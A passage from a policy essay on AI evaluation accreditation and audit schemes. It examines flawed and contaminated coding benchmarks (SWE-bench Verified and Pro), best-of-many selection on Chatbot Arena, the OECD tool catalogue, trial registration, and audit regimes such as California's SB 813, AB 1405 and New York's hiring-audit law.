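The government has also paid for some of the missing science, giving £10.5 million for a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (Horton, 2026, *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*). The centre's contract, published on the procurement site Find a Tender (2026), covers both research on how to evaluate highly capable AI and help for companies that want to validate their tools. This funding matters more to the objection than the code of ethics does, because an accreditor can't check methods against evidence that nobody has collected.

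Meanwhile, accreditation has gone ahead where standards already exist. UKAS accredited its first certifier of AI management systems, BSI (2025), in November 2025, ten weeks after the roadmap came out. ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US accreditor ANAB accredited an NVIDIA laboratory for inspecting robots and other physical AI systems. The laboratory inspects systems that other companies build with NVIDIA's safety technology. Neither credential covers tests of what the most capable models can do. If the easiest things to accredit come first, the public could see more and more accredited AI bodies while the evaluations that matter most for catastrophic risk remain unaccredited.

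Writing an immature method into a rule would be worse than leaving it out. Suppose a state had required every accredited evaluator in 2025 to measure time horizons with METR's task suite. By the following summer, the best models would have reached or passed the limit of what the suite could measure, and evaluators would have had to keep reporting numbers that METR itself didn't trust. Changing the rule might have taken a year or more. California's SB 813 avoids this problem by letting each applicant propose its own methods.

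Kalkar and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which officials add requirements for designation as the science develops. At first, officials would check what they can already verify, such as an evaluator's technical expertise, knowledge of the relevant field and quality control. Once researchers had validated a method for a particular purpose, officials would make its use a condition of designation. Each designation would also have a defined scope, which SB 813 doesn't require.

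A scheme that starts with a low standard risks making its early credential permanent. Evaluators who hold it will have no reason to ask for a harder exam, and developers who rely on their reports will have little reason to. The scheme could guard against this by having its first credentials expire after perhaps two years and requiring holders to pass a proficiency test to renew them. If nobody had built the test by then, the credentials would lapse, and that prospect would give evaluators and developers a reason to help pay for it.

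## What happens to the evidence once a test or tool is on an approved list?

A test that deserves its place on an approved list when it is added may no longer deserve it a year later, even if its questions haven't changed. Listing a test gives developers a reason to train for it, and can also spread its questions and answers more widely online and lead researchers to neglect competing tests. Reviewers may also start to cite the listing as evidence that the test works.

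### Two coding tests and the company that endorsed them

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether an AI model can fix faults in real software. Researchers published the original SWE-bench in 2023, using fault reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the code from before the fault was fixed, and writes its own fix. Hidden tests, taken from the human programmers' solution, check that the fault is gone and the rest of the software still works.

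Some of those hidden tests rejected good fixes. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. It released these as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and developers were soon routinely reporting scores on it for new models.

OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limits in the models or flaws in the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82.

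The most common flaw was a hidden test that required the fix to be written in one particular way. For example, one test looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix that used a different name would fail. In another case, the description covered one fault but the tests checked for fixes to three.

The 59.4% figure covers only problems that OpenAI picked because a model had struggled with them. But the 82 flawed problems are still 16% of the full 500. If no model could fairly pass them, the highest legitimate score was about 84%, and the best models had already reached 81%.

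The audit also found contamination, meaning that models had seen test material during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, over up to 15 turns, to find out what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem after GPT-5 had given it little more than the problem's ID. OpenAI didn't report how many of the 500 problems each model remembered, so the audit shows that contamination occurred but not how much it raised scores.

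The two defects made each other worse. A test that requires an unstated detail will fail a model that solves the problem as described and pass one that remembers the detail from its training data, so a contaminated model could outrank a more capable one. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required but the description omitted, and correctly recalled which version of the software had introduced it.

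It is hard to say how much of this the endorsement caused. The software projects were public long before OpenAI selected problems from them, so models might have trained on the answers anyway. The tests were faulty from the start, and the three engineers who reviewed each problem had missed the faults. The endorsement probably led more people to discuss the problems and post solutions, but its clearer effect was to keep the industry relying on faulty tests for 18 months.

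OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with longer and more realistic tasks. It retracted that recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's endorsement lasted | August 2024 to February 2026 | February to July 2026 |
| Size | 500 problems | 731 problems in the public part |
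| Rise in the best score | 74.9% to 80.9% in six months | 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months |
| What OpenAI audited | 138 problems that o3 often failed | All 731 with an automated filter, then 286 in depth |
| Engineers per problem | At least six | Five, for the 286 |
| Judged flawed | 59.4% of the 138 | 200 by AI agents and a researcher (27.4% of 731); 249 by the engineers (34.1%) |

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken. The true share could be higher, because nobody looked closely at the 445 problems that the filter passed.

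The audit figures also cast doubt on the best score of 80.3%, or 587 of the 731 problems. Only 531 problems were sound by the agents' count, and 482 by the engineers' count, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken problems, and perhaps more than 100. Some of these had tests too weak to detect an incomplete fix. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required.

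Other organisations had meanwhile begun to use the newly recommended test. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, published a chart of AI progress on it. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that CAIS checked its set-up by reproducing the score that OpenAI had reported for its GPT-5.4 model. This was a sensible way to check that CAIS was running the test correctly, but two organisations can get the same score from a faulty test.

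OpenAI created the first of these tests, endorsed both, audited both, and sells models that customers compare on them. A company in that position might want to drop a test on which its rivals do well, but OpenAI's findings mostly went against its own interest. OpenAI exposed contamination in its own models, admitted that its earlier review had missed flaws, and reversed its advice twice in five months. The first audit also has some outside support, since the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the test and now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The 30% estimate for SWE-bench Pro still rests on OpenAI's own review.

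Endorsing tests like these may still be worthwhile. SWE-bench Verified was better than the version it replaced, and a common test lets outsiders compare companies that would otherwise choose their own tests. Heavy use of SWE-bench Verified also gave people a reason to audit it, and the same flaws might have gone unnoticed in an obscure test.

### Choosing the best of 27 scores

A developer can improve its place on a ranking without ever seeing the answers. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking that began in 2023, has no answers to leak. A visitor types any question, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The organisers then fit the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for ranking competitors from their wins and losses. It gives each AI model a strength, s, chosen so that the predicted results match the votes as closely as possible:

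P(A beats B) = e^s(A) ÷ [e^s(A) + e^s(B)]

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests and 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that the organisers had let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

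Picking the best of many scores produces a score that is too high, even if nobody cheats. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 27 versions are equally good and luck shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A company that submits one version gets no such advantage. If the versions differ in quality, choosing the best is partly ordinary product development, and only the effect of luck is misleading. Counting only votes cast after the company had made its choice would remove most of that effect from the published score.

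Companies whose models appear more often also collect more of the public's questions and votes, which they can use in training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test drawn from the Arena's questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This suggests that developers can train for a test even when its questions change every day, probably because users' tastes and favourite topics change more slowly. The experiment doesn't show how far the model would have climbed the public ranking.

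Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that visitors saw one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals. They disclose this and say they told the organisers about their recommendations before publication.

The Arena's operators disputed the findings. They said every company was welcome to submit more models, so it wasn't unfair to the others when one company tested more. They also argued that it makes no sense to publish scores for models that the public can't use. They were more receptive to criticism of how they chose which models to show visitors. Their argument about unreleased models is a fair reason to keep a model's name private for a while, but not to hide how many versions a company tried before it announced a score.

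### The OECD's catalogue of tools

Lists of tools have a different problem, since many of the tools produce no public score that would reveal a fault. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, runs one of the largest lists. In July 2025 the list had 938 entries, covering software, guidelines, training courses and certification schemes meant to make AI trustworthy.

Anyone can submit a tool to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The OECD also collects software automatically from GitHub, taking only the projects most often copied or starred. Its page gives the cut-off as the top 10% in one place and the top 1% in another. ChatGPT labels each project by purpose and by the principle it serves, and someone reviews the labels. The OECD says it will remove any entry that hasn't been updated for two years.

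It is less clear what the OECD checks. The OECD tells people who submit a tool that it will vet their entry before publication, and the catalogue's main page says that staff vet submissions for accuracy and objectivity. But a disclaimer on the same page says that the OECD has not vetted or endorsed the tools, and a separate set of disclosures says that it doesn't independently verify what contributors tell it. These statements, which are spread over three pages, could all be true if staff check that an entry is relevant and fairly worded but don't check that the tool works.

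When nobody has checked whether a tool works, its popularity is weak evidence that it does. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), a survey of tools for AI audits, counted 116 that analyse a model's performance. These included the most popular AI-specific projects on GitHub, but practitioners doubted whether the methods were valid or reproducible, and one auditor was "still not convinced of the validity" of some of them. Even when researchers evaluate a tool, they may not test whether it works. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) reviewed 37 publications about evaluations of 27 tools. Most of the evaluations tested whether people found a tool usable, not whether it changed how they built AI.

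Kaye and Dixon (2023) examined 18 tools of this kind in detail, mostly from national governments, in *Risky Analysis*, a review for the World Privacy Forum, an American non-profit. Seven of the 18 (39%) mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three methods that researchers had criticised.

One of the three is the four-fifths rule, which American officials have used since 1978 as a first check for discrimination in hiring. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is below four-fifths and so counts as evidence of a problem. Officials warn that smaller gaps can also be unlawful and that larger ones sometimes aren't. Programmers have nevertheless turned the 80% threshold into code that they say detects or removes bias, and people use that code outside hiring and outside the United States.

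The other two methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each piece of input contributed to a model's output. They might suggest that a loan applicant's income mattered more than her age. Andrews writes in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* that people typically use them to explain a single decision, and that they can mislead anyone who relies on them to explain a complex model as a whole. Kaye and Dixon also cite researchers who attacked both methods and showed that neither worked as intended.

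Nine entries in the OECD's catalogue used SHAP, three used LIME and three used the four-fifths rule. The review gives the total as "at least 12", and Andrews reports 15. Neither total estimates how many poor tools the catalogue contained, because Kaye and Dixon looked only for three particular methods. The 39% figure also needs care, because they selected the 18 tools rather than drawing them at random, some of the seven only mention a disputed method, and they acknowledge that experts disagree about how well the methods work. Both belong to the OECD's network of AI experts, and Dixon helped create the catalogue, so they had little obvious reason to treat it harshly.

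Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's work on AI governance, told Andrews that the OECD agreed with the concerns. She said it couldn't vet every tool, didn't recommend any of them, and was working on a way for people to report problems. The catalogue now also includes technical standards from the AI Standards Hub (Khullar, *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue*). The catalogue's published entry rules still don't require evidence that a tool works.

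### Citing the list as evidence

The disclaimers don't stop people from treating the catalogue as a judgement. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software and audits, announced that the OECD had accepted several of its products, including its bias audits, and introduced them as "the approved tools".

Researchers also build on the OECD's list. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) counted how many of the 938 entries addressed each ethical principle. Transparency was the most common, followed by fairness and robustness, while far fewer tools addressed explainability, security or environmental impact. They used the OECD's labels without checking them, and say that their results depend on what the OECD chose to include.

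But Papademas and colleagues also conclude that practitioners have "ample resources" for dealing with fairness and transparency. A count of listed tools can't support that, because it doesn't show whether any of them works, and Kaye and Dixon had already found disputed fairness methods in the same catalogue. The counts also partly reflect the OECD's popularity cut-off and ChatGPT's labelling. If a later author cites Papademas and colleagues to show that good fairness tools exist, a reader who follows the references will find a list of tools but no test of them.

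### Where the studies go

A list also affects which tests researchers study. A student choosing a test for her thesis will probably pick one that reviewers recognise, and a funder may feel safer paying for work on a test with official backing. The listed test is then studied many times, while a rival that may be better is hardly studied at all.

Extra studies can make a bad test look good. Suppose a listed biology test can't predict real danger, and each study of it has a 5% chance of finding a link by luck. If researchers study it 20 times, the chance that at least one study will appear to support it is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). For an equally useless rival studied only once, the chance is 5%. If researchers tend to publish only favourable results, readers will see the evidence for the listed test but not the 19 or so studies that found nothing.

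There is little evidence that this happens with AI tests. CAIS's work on SWE-bench Pro fits the pattern, but CAIS might well have chosen that test without OpenAI's recommendation. An older American list better shows what can go wrong when a place on a list is valuable but has little evidence behind it.

The National Registry of Evidence-based Programs and Practices (NREPP) listed treatment and prevention programmes for mental illness and addiction. The federal agency responsible for mental health and addiction services ran it for about 20 years. Clinics and local officials used it to choose programmes, so developers had a lot to gain from being listed. For most of that time, developers submitted their own programmes for review.

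The agency suspended the registry in January 2018. Its head, Elinore McCance-Katz, complained that some entries rested on a single publication, which might be old, and that the evidence too often came from a dissertation. She also said that relying on developers' submissions had skewed the list and left out much of what people with serious mental illness needed. Her criticism shows that entries with very little evidence got in, but not how common they were, since she said she had not looked at every entry.

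Unlike many AI lists, NREPP published summaries of the studies behind its entries, so a careful reader could discover that a programme had only one study, run by its developer. But a busy official who wanted an "evidence-based" programme could rely on the listing without reading the summary.

### Registering a study before its result

Medicine also has a different kind of registry that makes evidence more reliable. Before a clinical trial begins, the researchers enter it in a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. They state which treatment they will test, on whom, and which result will count as the main one. This record makes it harder for them to hide a disappointing trial or change the question afterwards. Registration doesn't mean that the treatment works, or even that the trial is a good one.

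*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered in advance | None | All |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |

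One explanation is that researchers in the earlier period could measure several outcomes and present the most flattering one as the main result. The later trials give some support to this, since 12 of the 25 found a significant benefit on some other outcome related to heart disease. If the researchers had been free to choose their main result afterwards, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

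This was a comparison of two periods, not an experiment, so something other than registration could explain the fall. Ordinary care for heart disease had improved, which leaves a new drug less room to help, and researchers may already have found the treatments with the largest effects. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither changes in industry funding nor changes in placebo use explained the difference. Registration also needs someone to enforce it, because researchers sometimes register one main outcome and report another.

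The NREPP registry endorsed programmes based on existing results, which gave developers a reason to produce favourable results and submit only those. ClinicalTrials.gov is also a registry, but it records a study before anyone knows the result, so an entry doesn't help advertise the treatment, and it commits the researchers to a question whose answer may embarrass them.

An AI scheme could do the same for evaluations. Before testing a model, Larkfield, the invented biosecurity firm, would register the model's version, the set of questions, the number of attempts and the score that would count as dangerous, and promise to publish the result. If the developer then approached two more firms, the public would see three entries and expect three results. California's AB 1405 registers auditors, not individual audits.

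Registration would be easier to evade in AI than in medicine. A drug company can't easily run a large trial in secret and then register it as new, because the trial needs hundreds of patients and their doctors. An AI developer can run a known test on its own model a hundred times overnight, adjust the model until it passes, and then invite Larkfield to register an evaluation. Registration therefore works best when the developer can't practise on the questions beforehand.

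### How to keep a list up to date

Keeping the questions private is the obvious protection against both practice and leaks. Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against gaming, and want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking those the company picked. An approved list could help if it included several tests for each danger and the evaluator chose one after the developer had finished the model.

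But secrecy also makes tests harder for outsiders to check. Engineers found the faults in SWE-bench because they could read the tests that were hidden from the models, which outsiders can't do with a private benchmark. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators that hide some or all of how they test, including the data company Scale AI. Scale AI has both sold training data to AI developers and ranked their models, and outsiders can't easily check whether either business affects the other. Private questions also don't stay fully private, because the developer can usually record whatever an evaluator sends to its model.

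A reasonable compromise is to publish some of the questions, keep the rest private, and let an outside reviewer read all of them. If a model scores 85% on the public questions and 65% on private ones of equal difficulty, it has probably trained on the public set.

Expiry dates are hard to get right. A two-year listing would have kept both coding tests in place long after they had stopped being informative, since OpenAI's second recommendation lasted only five months. The OECD's two-year rule also removes only tools that nobody maintains, so a popular tool built on a disputed method can stay listed as long as someone updates its entry. It would be better to tie the review to how people use the test, for example by requiring an audit whenever the best score passes 70% or rises by 20 points in six months. SWE-bench Pro would have met the second condition well before OpenAI withdrew its support.

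Such audits are getting cheaper. OpenAI says AI agents can now find flaws that were once too expensive to look for at scale, although its agents judged fewer problems broken than its engineers did. A list's owner could run agents over every listed test each quarter and pay engineers to check what the agents flag.

Each entry should also name the exact version of the test. Epoch AI runs 484 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems, and in February 2026 it made large changes to the software that models use to attempt them. Scores from before and after that change aren't comparable, though both are called "SWE-bench Verified" scores. The model's version should be named too, because, as Singh and colleagues point out, the model on the Arena's ranking isn't necessarily the one that customers can buy.

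Publishing the reasons for each listing would do most to prevent circular citation. Kaye and Dixon recommend that catalogues state who made and funded a tool, how valid and reliable it is, and where people should not use it. An entry could also state what the list's owner checked. "We confirmed that the link works" and "two outside teams tested this on ten models" are both acceptable reasons for an entry, but only the second gives a reader grounds to rely on the tool. If the OECD put a statement like the first beside each product's name, vendors would find it harder to call their products approved.

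When a test comes off the list, whoever runs the list should say so and leave the old entry visible with the reason. OpenAI did this well, so anyone who had relied on its advice could find out why it had changed. The Arena handled removals badly. Singh and colleagues found that its organisers had silently retired 205 of the 243 public models, although only 47 appeared on the official list of retired models. Almost two-thirds of the 205 were open-weight or open-source. This also affected the ranking. A retired model gets no new votes, so its score depends on older questions and opponents, and the Bradley-Terry formula can give misleading results if those differ too much from the current ones.

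Singh and colleagues also propose that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to testing three versions at once. Publishing every score would make the Arena much like a trial registry, and would probably do more good than the cap, since readers could allow for 27 attempts if they knew about them.

The most demanding remedy is to keep a test on the list only if teams with no stake in it have replicated the finding that it works. This would have kept out NREPP's entries based on one study by the developer. For AI tests, it is hard to decide what to replicate. CAIS replicated a score, which is cheap, but the important finding to replicate is whether a high score predicts what the model does outside the test. For a coding test, outside teams could ask programmers whether they would accept the model's fixes into their own projects.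 Larkfield's biology questions would need laboratory trials with harmless substitutes, which take months and cost far more than the test. If the list's owner required two such trials for every listing, the list might be empty for years. The owner could instead list new tests as provisional and print the number of independent replications beside each name, even when that number is zero.

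## Do these schemes legitimise the practices they are meant to check?

Critics say that a weak scheme can be worse than none, because it makes unproven practices look respectable. Their argument has four steps:

1. People trust a practice more once a government or respected body has listed it.
2. The listing doesn't track quality closely enough to justify the extra trust.
3. The extra trust reduces the pressure on developers and governments to adopt stronger checks.
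4. The scheme therefore protects the practices it should be testing.

A scheme could do this kind of harm even while improving the systems it covers. Suppose, with invented figures, that each hospital in a region considers buying the same 100 AI tools, of which 20 are faulty. Each hospital's own tests catch half of the faulty tools, so ten get through. A listing scheme then prompts developers to fix three of the 20. A hospital that keeps testing now lets through eight or nine faulty tools, but one that trusts the list and stops testing lets through all 17. On these figures, the average number of faulty tools per hospital is higher than before the scheme if more than about 18% of hospitals stop testing.

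The result depends on how many people relax when they see the listing, and on whether they were doing anything useful beforehand.

### Does a label make people trust AI more?

In some settings they do. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302. A certification label significantly raised people's stated trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, and the effect was larger when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about personal data more readily than worries about performance. Safety evaluations mostly concern performance and behaviour, so a label based on them might reassure people less.

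Other results are weaker. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on automated investment advice, describes the evidence on labels as mixed. It cites a 2024 study in which AI certification labels had no effect, and a 2008 study whose participants may not have recognised or understood the label. In a survey it also cites, about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisors called designations or certifications very important when looking for a financial adviser, though what investors say they value may differ from what they act on.

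The same paper describes a "trust tipping point", a level of trustworthiness below which a label raises trust in a system and above which it adds nothing. If that is right, labels raise trust most in doubtful products, and TRUSTe's record suggests that doubtful firms can also be the most eager to get them.

People may also care who issues the label. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) had mixed feelings about companies certifying themselves, and one wanted a central body so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". But they made 20 remarks sceptical of AI in general and eight sceptical of regulation, so a government label won't reassure everyone.

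All of this concerns labels on products. A listing for an evaluator is one step further from the product, and its most important readers are probably journalists, corporate customers, judges and legislators. California's lists are still empty, so nobody can yet measure how they respond to an entry.

Early news coverage suggests that some people will read too much into an auditor's registration. CBS News' headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is wrong, because neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires developers to undergo an audit. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* says that SB 813 creates a standards commission, which legislators had removed from the bill. It also describes the AB 1405 registry as a way to check auditors' credentials, although the law doesn't require the state to check them. People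 who see a registration number in an advertisement will know much less than these reporters, who were writing about public documents.

The Business Software Alliance, which opposed SB 813, warned in a letter to the bill's author, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), that a state designation "can itself convey credibility to customers, courts, and the public". The association would rather not have third-party audits at all, but I think it is probably right on this point.

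### Audit as ritual

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, gave the best-known account of how an audit can reassure people without testing much. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he asked why auditing had spread so quickly through British public services when there was little evidence that it improved them.

Power argues that an auditor can't watch every lesson in a school or every operation in a hospital, so he examines the organisation's own system for controlling quality. The organisation responds by building a system that is easy to examine, with targets, forms and an office to manage them. The auditor confirms that the system exists and that staff follow it. This reassures the public about the teaching or the surgery, which the auditor may hardly have looked at. Power calls this a ritual of verification. He also observes that it continues after scandals,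 because people blame the particular auditor and ask for more audits.

Sociologists call the gap between formal compliance and real practice "decoupling", a term from Meyer and Rowan's work in the 1970s. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt the structures outsiders expect, then keep them separate from daily work because they would interfere with it.

An AI developer could pass an audit without lying, even if its safety reviews had no effect on its releases. Suppose its safety framework requires a risk review before every release. The compliance team completes each review, but managers have already fixed the release date and will not move it whatever the review finds. An auditor who checks the files will find every review in order. To discover the problem, she would have to ask how often a review had delayed a release or changed a model, and then talk to the engineers.

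Power's argument is an interpretation of British institutions, not a measurement, and almost any audit could be made to fit it. Westphal and Zajac tested a related idea on large American companies, some of which adopted plans to tie chief executives' pay to long-term performance but made little use of them. In *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), they found that shareholders could react favourably to the adoption of such a plan even if the company didn't use it, and that these gestures deterred more substantial reforms. These findings support most of the critics' argument, though they come from a field far from AI.

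Decoupling doesn't always last. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a formal budgeting procedure largely for show. Some of the people it hired to run the procedure believed in it, and as they gained influence, the agency began to actually budget that way. Safety staff hired to satisfy an AI developer's auditors could have the same effect if they gained a say over releases.

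Plenty of evidence shows that credentials can fail to reflect quality. Responsible Care's members did no better than other chemical firms, and the OECD's catalogue lists tools that use disputed methods. Two cases from hiring software show more precisely where an AI audit can diverge from the practice it covers.

### HireVue's audit

HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants, including through video interviews. In January 2021 it publicised an audit by ORCAA, a consulting firm founded by Cathy O'Neil, a prominent critic of harmful algorithms. HireVue quoted ORCAA as concluding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

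Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, read the report and objected that it didn't support so broad a claim. The audit covered one particular use of the software, the assessment of candidates early in their careers. It had not examined the facial analysis that had drawn most of the criticism. (HireVue announced at about the same time that it was dropping facial analysis, which may have done more for applicants than the audit did.)

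ORCAA may have done careful work on the question it was given, but HireVue used its publicity to present a narrow finding as general reassurance. Accrediting ORCAA wouldn't have stopped that, and might have made the publicity more persuasive. A scheme can prevent this only by controlling what clients say about an audit, or by making the auditor publish the audit's scope where readers of the publicity will see it.

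### New York City's hiring law

New York City made audits compulsory for certain automated hiring tools. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using these tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is the tool's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the group with the highest selection rate. If the tool picks 30% of male applicants and 18% of female applicants, the women's ratio is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 may keep using the tool, though it could still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave much to the auditor, including how to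 get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Few audits appeared. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and the required notices from 13 (3.3%).

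These figures don't mean that the other 373 employers were breaking the law. Some won't have used such tools, and employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. An employer that decides it isn't covered doesn't have to explain why. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is exempt or in breach, which is the "null compliance" of the paper's title. An employer whose tool has a poor ratio has an obvious reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply, so the published audits may overrepresent tools with good ratios.

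City officials did little to check whether companies were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's consumer protection department had enforced the law. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, as enforcement of AB 1405 will, and had received two in two years.

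New York's experience is strong evidence that an audit rule can be in force while hardly anyone audits. It is weaker evidence that such a rule legitimises the practice it is meant to check. Nobody has shown that the rule made job applicants trust hiring software more, and most applicants probably never saw any of the 18 reports.

### What an audit is worth in court

Protection from lawsuits is the most valuable benefit a credential could give a developer, and SB 813 originally offered broad protection. Under the March 2025 version, certification by a state-designated private body would have been a defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

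*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of one version of the bill, gives the example of a company that buys a certified AI application for self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under that version, the family would have had no claim against the company or the developer. The committee warned that certified developers would have little economic reason to do more than the minimum, and that certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards. It also reported that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, thought only a handful of organisations could qualify as certifiers and counted itself among them.

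That bill would have fitted the critics' argument almost perfectly. The bill's author soon agreed to weaken the defence to a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. The enacted law weakens the defence much further. According to the text CalMatters reproduces, an audit performed under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

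In a hypothetical case, a developer can spend $1 million a year on a safeguard that cuts the annual chance of a $500 million accident from 1% to 0.5%. How much the safeguard saves the developer depends on how likely the victims are to win in court.

| Legal effect of the audit | Victims' chance of winning | Average yearly saving from the safeguard | Worth $1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | $1.5 million | Yes |
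| Relevant evidence | 50% | $1.25 million | Yes |
| Strong presumption of due care | 20% | $0.5 million | No |
| Complete defence | 0% | Nothing | No |

The table doesn't account for the fact that skipping a cheap safeguard would make a developer look careless, which would help victims wherever they could still sue. Even so, a credential can make a developer less careful if it nearly guarantees that the developer will win in court, but probably won't if it serves only as evidence.

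It isn't clear how much the enacted clause changes. Mondaq's law-firm note suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but says the exact meaning is uncertain. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the 2025 version, told the Senate committee that courts could already consider whether a company had followed industry standards. If so, the clause mostly confirms what judges could already do.

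The wording is also odd. The clause makes it relevant that an audit took place but does not mention how well the developer did, so a developer could point to an audit that went badly, although the victim's lawyers would presumably then point to the findings. The clause also does not require an IVO to have performed the audit. It requires only a standard "identified under this chapter", and the Business Software Alliance complained that the bill never explained who identifies a standard or how.

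The association's larger worry was that companies would feel obliged to get audits in case someone sued them. It wanted the law to state that a decision not to hire an IVO can't be used to establish fault. The enacted text doesn't say this, though it does rule out liability based solely on failing to meet a standard. A victim's lawyer could therefore try to argue that a careful developer would have had an audit. This would increase the pressure on developers, contrary to what the critics predict, but a company that wants an audit only to protect itself in court has a strong incentive to buy the cheapest one that would do so.

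### Does a weak scheme delay a strong law?

The best evidence that voluntary measures relieve political pressure comes from environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

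The result only partly applies to AI. It would apply most directly to a voluntary agreement like the White House accord, which six leading companies signed. AB 1405 is a law, and voters may see it as a first step rather than a substitute. People's answers in an experiment also don't show what a legislature would do.

Some past schemes have legitimised the practices they were meant to check, and others haven't. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission advised Congress that a law on online privacy wasn't yet appropriate, and cited new privacy seals as one encouraging sign of self-regulation. A year later it found seals on only about 8% of a random sample of websites, and a majority of commissioners recommended legislation. Congress didn't pass the general online privacy law they asked for. The seals had helped justify at least a year's delay, though businesses would have opposed the law anyway.

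Organic food in the United States, by contrast, moved from voluntary certification to government regulation. Private groups were certifying farms in the 1970s, Congress passed a law on organic standards in 1990, and national rules took effect in 2002. The government now accredits certifiers, including private ones, to apply those rules. The voluntary schemes gave officials a model and people who knew how to certify farms.

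None of these cases settles the question, because nobody can observe which laws would have passed if the voluntary scheme had never existed.

California's recent history gives the defenders some support. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the July hearing, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), lists several bills that once required independent AI audits. An annual audit requirement was dropped from SB 53, the law on safety frameworks, and similar provisions were dropped from bills on companion chatbots and health care. By July 2026 the state had enacted no audit requirement of this kind.

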